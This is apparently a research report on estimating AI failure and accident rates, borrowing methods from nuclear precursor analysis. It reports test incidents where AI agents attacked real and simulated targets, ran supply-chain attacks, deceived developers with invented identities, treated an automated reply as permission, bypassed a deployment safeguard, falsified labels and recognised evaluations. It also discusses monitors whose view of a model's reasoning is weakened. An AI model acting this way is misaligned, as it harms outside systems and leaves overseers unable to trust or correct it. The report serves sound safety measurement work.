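An analyst needs a rule for turning a cluster of failures into a count. A workable one is to treat failures as a single precursor if they happened in one episode, if one influenced the others, or if they had the same temporary trigger. The cluster then adds one to n, the number of events behind the rate. Its conditional accident probability has to reflect everything that failed in it. If p(K) is that probability for a cluster of K failures, then

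accident rate = ν × E[p(K)].

The model's weights should not count as a temporary trigger, because grouping by weights would reduce a version's entire record to one event, and the developer could not estimate how often that version causes trouble. Under this rule, the June and July message boards at OpenAI are separate precursors because the company erased the messages in between, though both are evidence of the same underlying flaw.

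| Case | Raw count | Count for the rate | What the severity depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | About 700 agents | 1 | Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries |
| AISI exercises | 19 actions | At most 10 | Repeated attempts within a run |
| Irregular's mistaken domain | Runs by several developers' models | 1 | Every run that breached the site |

Counting the 700 agents as separate events would make the rate look far more certain than it is. With 700 independent events, the 95% margin of error would be about 7%. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events over the same exposure runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

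Scoring the attack as if only one agent had taken part would be just as misleading. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards and causing an accident. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the safeguards stop either all the agents or none, that chance stays at 1 in 1,000, but if one agent succeeds, all 700 do. The expected number of successes is 0.7 in both cases, and it could be higher if the agents share what they learn.

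The rule also helps with a dispute about Irregular's tests. Irregular says its customers' disclosures "are not materially separate incidents" because they stem from one scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Counting them as one works for estimating how often Irregular's test environments fail in this way, but estimating the harm requires counting each breach, because every additional one can do damage. An analyst needs both numbers, and Irregular did not publish a total.

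Incident databases can also lead to double counting. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries from August 6 that appear to describe the same breach by a Meta model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Anyone who counted entries would record two events with different outcomes.

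### From tests to ordinary use

None of these cases provides a rate for ordinary use, because they all occurred in tests under unusual conditions. AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. OpenAI's agents also ran with reduced safeguards, and the company claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. METR did not investigate that claim, but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

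But failures can also cluster in ordinary use for the same reasons. Many customers' agents may depend on the same online tool, which can break for all of them at once. Deployed agents may also be able to influence one another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that personal agents can reach each other through email, Slack and shared documents, much as OpenAI's test agents did through the software store. He warns that this provides what is needed for a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself from one system to the next.

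## Failure rates that change with each model version

An analyst who divides a count of precursors by exposure assumes that the process that produced them stayed the same, whether the failures came singly or in clusters. Under this assumption, called stationarity, old and new observations are interchangeable. Ten reactors watched for ten years provide as much evidence as a hundred watched for one, and the past rate can be used as a forecast.

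If the rate has changed, pooling still produces an average. With a rate of λ₁ over an exposure of T₁ and a rate of λ₂ over an exposure of T₂, the pooled estimate should come out near

(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂) / (T₁ + T₂).

A failure rate pooled across model versions is a fair summary of the whole period. It works as a forecast only if the same mix of versions handles future episodes, but retired versions won't handle any.

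### The nuclear rate after Three Mile Island

The reactor programme's first two sets of results differed by a factor of 14. Sattison reports an estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, many plants had to change their equipment and operating practices.

Analysts found 58 precursors in the two later years, compared with 169 in the eleven before, so precursors had not become rarer. But the later ones were less dangerous, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protective features and less coupling between the failures. A single estimate for all thirteen years, giving each year equal weight, would be about 2.0 × 10⁻³, twelve times the estimate for the last two years.

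Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, also find an improvement of about two orders of magnitude in the United States after Three Mile Island. They calculate a worldwide average rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year from five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, but say this average doesn't apply to a specific site or to the present.

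Some of the apparent change over the years came from changes in how the analysts defined a precursor. In 1987 they identified 63 precursors, but only 33 reached the threshold of 10⁻⁶ that the programme introduced that year. The 1988 report listed 32, all above the threshold. The drop from 63 to 32 was almost entirely due to the new definition.

The number of precursors fell again, from 27 in 1992 to 16 in 1993 and nine in 1994, but the causes of this fall are harder to separate. Analysts had started to give plants credit for backup equipment and procedures that the older models left out, and in 1994 they switched to more detailed models. The backup equipment was a real improvement, but the new models could have changed the scores by themselves. Sattison concludes that it would not be appropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports.

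The NRC gives two more reasons for caution in its description of the programme. Screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually dropped failures that left a backup working, so the early counts are probably too low, which would hide part of the fall in the number of precursors. The simplified calculations used until 1992 may also have overstated the risk of some events, which would exaggerate the fall in risk.

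### What a trend test can detect

The NRC now tests for trends every year. It calculates a p-value, the probability that a trend at least as strong would appear by chance if the rate had been constant, and declares a trend if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The number of precursors per year fell significantly between 1969 and 2023. The last decade looks flat, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*:

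| Precursors, 2015–2024 | Trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.6 |
| Conditional probability of 10⁻⁴ or more | None | 0.6 |
| Loss of off-site power | None | 0.4 |
| Failed emergency diesel generators | None | 0.2 |
| At boiling-water reactors | Decreasing | 0.05 |
| Total risk from precursors | None | 0.7 |

The 74 precursors in that decade are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. (The NRC released the programme's 2025 annual report in June 2026.) Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that oversight and the operators' efforts are working.

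The test is too weak to support much confidence in that. Suppose the 74 precursors occurred independently in a fleet of constant size. If the true rate had doubled between the first year and the last, a standard test for a steady rise would have detected it only about half the time. For the test to detect a rise four times in five, the rate would need to have almost tripled. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the events are not all independent. The 2024 list counts one failed diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant twice, once for each reactor.

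The total risk is even harder to track because two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of it. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the programme's record, but the test still shows no trend in them over the decade. "No trend" means that the data are consistent with either a constant rate or a substantial change.

### What changes in an AI system

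An AI developer rarely has ten years of data. OpenAI published the safety report for its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by December 1 AISI was reporting on a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

New weights can change what a model does from one version to the next. In AISI's hardest hacking exercise, Zero Energy, a model must take over a simulated company network that has no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

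The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody defended the network while they attacked it, and a wrongly configured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This amounts to advice against pooling old data with new for this kind of risk.

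The prompts, tools and safeguards around a model can also change while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a simulated hacking exercise in which AISI looked for attacks on targets outside the exercise. AISI found such behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when it reworded them to rule out access more explicitly. One edit to the prompt cut the rate thirtyfold, so a developer who rewrites a prompt after a near miss needs to start a new count of failures.

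Third, a version's failure rate changes if users start asking for different things. Suppose a model fails in one episode out of 1,000 on database migrations and never on anything else. If migrations grow from 1% to 5% of its episodes, its overall failure rate rises from 10 to 50 per million, with no change to the model or its surroundings.

Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI described a new use for the model in always-on agents called "dots". These agents also complicate the unit of exposure, because an agent that never finishes its task has one endless episode, which could contain any number of failures.

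Finally, a precursor can prompt a repair. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put strict controls on training and testing, and it later extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involves tools. When AISI discovered in July that agents had attacked real targets, it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also stopped related tests and withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment, so the rate from the July runs applies to a set-up that no longer exists.

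Effective repairs lower the failure rate from one model version to the next, but growing capability can raise it. An analyst therefore can't call the old version's rate a cautious estimate for the new one without knowing which effect is larger.

### The same behaviour in successive versions

AISI's most direct comparison is about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI designed the test after several models had tried this on real open-source projects. The model being tested gets a hard hacking task that previous attempts have failed to solve, and it finds internet access that seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate everything it encounters, so it can't reach any real system. AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off.

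The earlier GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer who measured caution by counting requests for permission would have ranked Astra the safest of the three.

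The 29.2% depends on more than Astra's weights. The system card reports 12% for what appears to be the same test, and AISI may have changed the set-up or the way it counted in between. The figure also reflects ability as well as inclination, because a model must both try and succeed to complete an attack. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

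Other tests of the same two versions point the other way:

| Behaviour and test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed supply-chain attack (AISI simulation) | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 times as often |
| Serious misbehaviour (replayed coding tasks) | 0.135% | 0.063% | about half as often |
| Minor misbehaviour (replayed coding tasks) | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% less often |
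| False data labels (Apollo's research task) | 36% | 0.17% | about 1/200 as often |

For the coding tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 records of its staff using its coding agent and had each model continue from the same point in each task. A monitor then graded what the model did. "Serious" covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the flags are independent, the true reduction from Sol to Astra is probably between 30% and 70%.

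Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol and Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one task.

No single correction factor converts Sol's failure rates into Astra's. Even within the coding tasks, where misbehaviour fell overall, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. An analyst therefore can't estimate Astra's rate for one behaviour by adjusting Sol's rate to match the change in another behaviour.

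Comparisons between versions can also favour the newer model because of how testers choose the inputs. OpenAI built one set of attack prompts to get past earlier models and notes that it therefore expects those models to have lower refusal rates. If testers collect prompts on which Sol failed, a successor that fails just as often, but on different prompts, will look much safer. The incidents behind AISI's supply-chain test also involved earlier models, so this effect should, if anything, have favoured Astra.

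OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. It now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of six. Its figures for older models may also come from later updates of those models, so one product name can cover several model versions. Sattison found the same problem in the nuclear reports. Nuclear analysts can rescore an old event with a new risk model, as they did in the 1990s for the events of 1982 and 1983, but they can't run the old plants again. An AI developer that has kept the old weights can do better by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and grading them the same way.

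### When models recognise a test

A model's failure rate can differ between testing and use even if its weights stay the same, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

The replayed tasks were fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a judge model the real and replayed versions of a task, the judge picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. On tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness of being evaluated does not explain the improvement.

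Apollo found much more evaluation awareness in its own tests. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned being in an evaluation, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Let a be the share of test episodes in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate is then

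r = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware).

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the remaining episodes is r / (1 − a), where r is the measured rate and a is the share of tests it recognises. At a = 0.506, that is about twice the measured rate. But if the model recognised 95% of tests and mentioned it in only half of them, the true rate would be twenty times the measured rate. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so what the model writes may not be a reliable basis for estimating a.

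Models that recognize a simulation can also fail more often in tests than they would in real settings. AISI points out that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence about real settings. But in previous incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their scope. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could therefore still attack a real one by mistake.

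AISI's July exercise, which ran on the live internet, allows a rough comparison with the later simulations. Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, or 2.9%, and completed attacks in 6.3% of the simulations. The 95% interval for one run in 35 is about 0.1% to 15%, so the results are compatible. However, the two rates are for different behaviour, and 35 runs would be too few to reveal even a large gap between simulation and reality.

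### Two versions and one misleading average

Suppose a developer's older version issued 2 destructive commands in a million episodes, and the newer one issued 20 in a million:

| Data | Events | Episodes | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 2 | 1 million | 2 | 0.2 to 7 |
| Newer version | 20 | 1 million | 20 | 12 to 31 |
| Both pooled | 22 | 2 million | 11 | 7 to 17 |

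The pooled rate of 11 describes neither version, since it is more than five times the older version's rate of 2 and about half the newer version's rate of 20. Pooling also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the interval from 7 to 17 excludes both versions' rates.

In this case the developer can see that something changed. If both versions had the same rate, a split as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 times. Earlier on, the evidence would be much weaker. After 100,000 episodes of each version, the developer might have seen two events from the newer version and none from the older one. If the rates were equal, both events would come from the newer version a quarter of the time.

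The pooled rate also depends on how long the older version stayed in service. If that version had run for ten million episodes with 20 events, the pooled rate would be 3.6 per million, although neither version would be safer.

### Carrying evidence forward

The most direct remedy is to analyse each version separately. This assumes stationarity only within a version, but a new version starts with no record. After 100,000 episodes without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is still 30 per million, so the developer could not rule out the newer version's rate of 20 per million. Every change of prompt, tool or permission splits the record further.

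Another option is to keep the old data but give them less weight. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the older version, the estimate becomes

(n_new + w × n_old) / (T_new + w × T_old).

The table applies this to the example, with events from the newer version arriving at their expected rate:

| Weight on older version | At launch | After 100,000 episodes | After 1 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
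| 1 | 2 per million | 3.6 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2 per million | 11 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 2 per million | 18.4 | 19.8 |
| 0 | no estimate | 20 | 20 |

At launch, any positive weight on the old data gives the same estimate, the old rate of 2. A smaller weight makes the estimate respond faster to new data and widens the uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the rate has risen or fallen. Discounting by age also assumes that behaviour drifts gradually, whereas a developer replaces the model's weights all at once.

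A hierarchical model estimates how much failure rates differ between versions and weights the old data accordingly. It treats each version's rate as a draw from a shared distribution. If past versions had similar rates, the model pulls the estimate for a new version towards their average. If their rates varied widely, it relies mainly on the new version's own record. AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical framework of this kind for evaluations.

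The method assumes that the next version's failure rate will resemble a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier versions' rates, and a new training method could easily make that assumption false. The method also needs many versions. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 2 and 20 per million is 6.3. Even if the developer treats the spread between these two rates as the true spread, the 95% range for a third version runs from about 0.1 to 300 per million. Ten past versions with the same spread would narrow that range only slightly, because most of its width comes from real differences between versions.

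Change detection instead tests whether the rate has changed. The developer could raise an alarm whenever a block of 100,000 episodes contains three or more events. At 2 events per million episodes, a false alarm would occur about once in 870 blocks. If the rate rose to 20 per million, about one block in three would trigger the alarm, so the developer would typically notice after 300,000 episodes and six events.

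Change detection assumes that the monitor stays the same, because a better monitor would find more events and set off the alarm even if the agent had not changed. It is most useful for unannounced changes, such as a shift in traffic or an altered online tool, since the developer already knows when it replaced the weights. It is much less useful when the first event could be the accident itself.

A developer can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, so the old record gives an upper bound on the new version's failure rate. OpenAI reports a comparison of the kind this argument needs, finding that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The argument holds only if the old record is reliable and the comparison covers the behaviour that could cause the accident. AISI's supply-chain test shows how an overall improvement can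 hide a large increase in one dangerous behaviour.

The comparison must also be large enough to detect changes in rare behaviours. Among 54,218 tasks, a behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes would appear 0.05 times on average, so even a tenfold increase would probably go unnoticed. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

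The accident rate can rise even if misbehaviour becomes less frequent, because each case may be more likely to cause an accident. If the rate of misbehaviour, λ, falls to 0.47 of its old value, as the serious flags did in OpenAI's test, the accident rate still rises if the conditional accident probability, p, grows by a factor of more than about 2.1. Astra's success in Zero Energy is one reason to expect a higher p, and another is that monitors can learn less from its reasoning than before. Neither result measures p in ordinary use, and OpenAI has added a monitor to Astra's public deployment that should lower p.

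### The case for continuity

Treating each version as unrelated to the others would also be a mistake. Wheatley and colleagues face a similar objection to pooling reactor data, that plants differ too much from one another and change too much over time. They reply that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face the same main dangers, and that every major nuclear accident had precursors. They consider these similarities sufficient for their purpose, an order-of-magnitude estimate.

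Successive AI models are connected in similar ways. A developer often reuses data, training methods and graders, and the same staff decide what counts as good behaviour. If training rewards one model for finishing a task despite obstacles, the next may learn the same habit but show it more or less often. OpenAI describes Astra's misbehaviour partly as excessive persistence in getting around restrictions. In one replayed task, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

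AISI's supply-chain test is good evidence that the causes of failures can persist even when failure rates change. In July, most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI then built a test based on recent incidents and found similar behaviour in two OpenAI models, at very different rates. The earlier incidents helped AISI decide what to test, but it could not have predicted the 29.2% rate from them. OpenAI similarly checks each new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's training to refuse) from previous rounds of testing.

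Continuity helps least with failures that no earlier version has shown. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, so its record would have given no warning about Sol or Astra. AISI calls detecting such new failures "an urgent and open technical question". The nuclear industry has not solved it either. Wheatley and colleagues cite evidence that the NRC's risk models had missed 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010, more than twenty years after the programme began.

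## Rare events per episode across billions of episodes

How many failures a developer should expect depends on how much people use the model as well as on its failure rate. If each of n episodes has a probability p of producing some event, the expected number of events is n × p. If the episodes are also independent, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is very nearly 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

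Nuclear Engineering International counts 95 US reactors under the NRC's oversight, including one, Palisades, that has yet to restart. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The table assumes one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and one AI failure per billion episodes with a single episode per user each week:

| | US reactors, one year | ChatGPT, one week |
|---|---|---|
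| n | 95 | 1.2 billion |
| p | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Expected events | 0.0095 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one, if independent | 0.95% | 70% |

At these rates the reactors would have one accident in about a century, and ChatGPT would have about one event a week.

For the reactors, the expected number of events and the chance of at least one are almost equal, so it hardly matters which an analyst uses. The gap between them grows as the expected number, n × p, approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in its example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

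The episodes counted in n must be of the same kind as those used to measure p. A model that is only writing a birthday poem in a chat can't delete a database, so that chat shouldn't be counted with tasks where deletion is possible. If a developer measured p on agents with access to files, n is the number of such agent tasks, which may be a small part of all traffic.

### What dependence changes

The expected number stays the same however the episodes depend on one another, because averages add up regardless. The chance of at least one event can change a great deal. In each row below, the expected number is 1.2 a week:

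| Case | Chance of at least one event in a week | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent episodes | 70% | about 2 |
| Events always come in clusters of 100 | 1.2% | about 100 |
| The model version probably never fails, but may fail often | 1% | 120 |

In the bottom row, the analyst is 99% sure that the version never produces the event and gives a 1% chance to a rate of 10⁻⁷. That rate would produce about 120 events a week, so a single week without any would practically rule it out. A clean week is much weaker evidence against clusters, because nearly 99% of weeks would be clean even if events came in clusters.

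A developer who knows p, the chance of an event in each episode, also knows that the chance of at least one event in n episodes is at most n × p, even if the episodes are dependent. For example, if the expected number of events (n × p) is 0.01, the chance of at least one is at most 1%.

### Why screening single events fails

The NRC's threshold removes any event with a conditional core damage probability below 10⁻⁶, which for reactors excludes very little of the total risk. Sattison's figures for 1984 to 1986, before the threshold existed, include 53 events that would have fallen below it. Their probabilities add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ even at the top of their bands. The worst event of those years had a probability of at least 10⁻², or 500 times that total.

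Suppose a type of AI near miss has a conditional accident probability of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the nuclear threshold, and occurs 100,000 times a day. It would cause an accident about every 100 days on average, but an analyst who applied the nuclear rule would discard all these near misses.

| Type of near miss | Conditional accident probability | How often | Above the nuclear threshold? | Expected accidents per year |
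|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻³ | Once a month | Yes | 0.012 |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 a day | Yes | 0.37 |
| C | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 a day | No | 3.7 |

Ranking single events by severity puts A first and C last, but C causes about 300 times as many accidents as A. Whether small events matter depends on how fast their number grows as their severity falls. Corcoran roughly estimated that there are ten events at each level for every one at the next level up. If each event were also a tenth as likely to lead to an accident as one at the next level up, every level would contribute equally to the risk, and no threshold could safely exclude the lower ones.

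Lowering the threshold is impractical. For reactors, the events below the threshold add at most about 0.0002 expected accidents a year. To keep the total from discarded events that low with 100,000 AI events a day, a developer would need a threshold of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Nobody can estimate a conditional accident probability that precisely, especially when it depends on how often several safeguards fail together.

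The analyst can instead score each type of near miss by multiplying its rate by its conditional accident probability. This requires counting events that the nuclear rule would have excluded, and it makes the result depend on how broadly the analyst defines a type. If someone divided type C into 1,000 subtypes with 100 events a day each, every subtype would cause an accident only once in about 270 years, and all of them might look negligible. Errors in the probability also matter more. If the true value for type C is 10⁻⁶, accidents happen every ten days.

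### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer tests a version on a few thousand episodes but wants to know how it will behave over billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method based on elicitation probabilities, meaning how likely each query is to elicit a harmful answer. These probabilities are informative even if no test produces a failure. A query that elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe in a single try, but it is much riskier than a query that does so once in a billion.

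They first estimated the elicitation probability of every test query. Sampling thousands of answers to each query would take a lot of compute, so in most experiments they instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword in it. This calculation takes a single pass through the model.

Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the points for the highest scores lie close to a straight line. They fit that line and extend it to queries rarer than any in the test.

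On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of 2/3, so the line continues like this:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
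| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

The chance that a deployment produces at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each query has its own elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single query fails often.

They tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how readily Claude models gave away harmful information. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to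 all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
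| Misaligned actions: share of prompts that cause them | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The method did better throughout, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. The error for misaligned actions was only 0.06, partly because those probabilities were high, which left little room to be wrong by a factor of ten.

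A model can also give the same harmful instructions in many wordings, so a single fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help in general. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecast for the worst query was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. It correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst query in deployment would succeed more than half the time but no test query had.

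None of the experiments projected much beyond a thousand times the number of test queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion episodes means projecting to more than a million times that number. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but checking it would require the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change what they ask.

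### Tests and extensions of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for only 2,050 further prompts.

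They trace such errors to three sources. The highest scores in a small test are partly luck, which usually makes the forecast too high. The true relationship may also curve away from the line in either direction. Finally, the test may lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 contains about three. Neither a line nor a better curve fitted to ordinary prompts gives any information about the attacks.

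Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model until a forecast from a small test matched its worst behaviour on a larger set. In a game where the model had to protect a password, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer.

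Measuring elicitation probabilities takes so much computation that Jones and colleagues had to rely on fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues address this by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampling from this unsafe version, and correcting for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

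Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Harmless-looking changes in wording also affected compliance. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of compliance rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ under the worst of 25 rewordings.

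Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than predicting for a real deployment. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets, and the set they predicted was little more than twice as large as the one they measured. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions to models that answer without reasoning first.

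In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in models available only through their answers. They work in stages, each time finding the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generating similar prompts, and raising the threshold. They multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage to get the overall probability, so three stages with a pass rate of one in ten would give 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. But another model's vocabulary determines which prompts they draw, and the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

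*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable output, and proposes using such estimates to improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. All these methods give a probability for a set or distribution of inputs that the researcher chose. To convert that probability into an expected number of accidents, a developer still has to know how real traffic compares with those inputs.

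### What scale gives back

High volume also makes rates easier to estimate. The agent from the earlier examples issues 10,000 destructive commands a week. If the commands are independent, its developer can estimate their rate from one week of data with a standard error of about 1%, compared with about 30% for a reactor analyst who has ten events.

A long record without events is also informative. If 3 billion episodes pass without an event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ on the probability per episode. At 1.2 billion episodes a week, that takes two and a half weeks. By the same rule, 95 reactors would have to run for more than 300 years without an accident to establish a bound of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

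That bound depends on the effective sample size, on an unchanged model and traffic, and on a detector that would have detected the event. If the detector detects only 1 in 100 such events, the bound is 100 times higher, and if it can't detect them at all, the clean record provides no bound.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between OpenAI users and an older model, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

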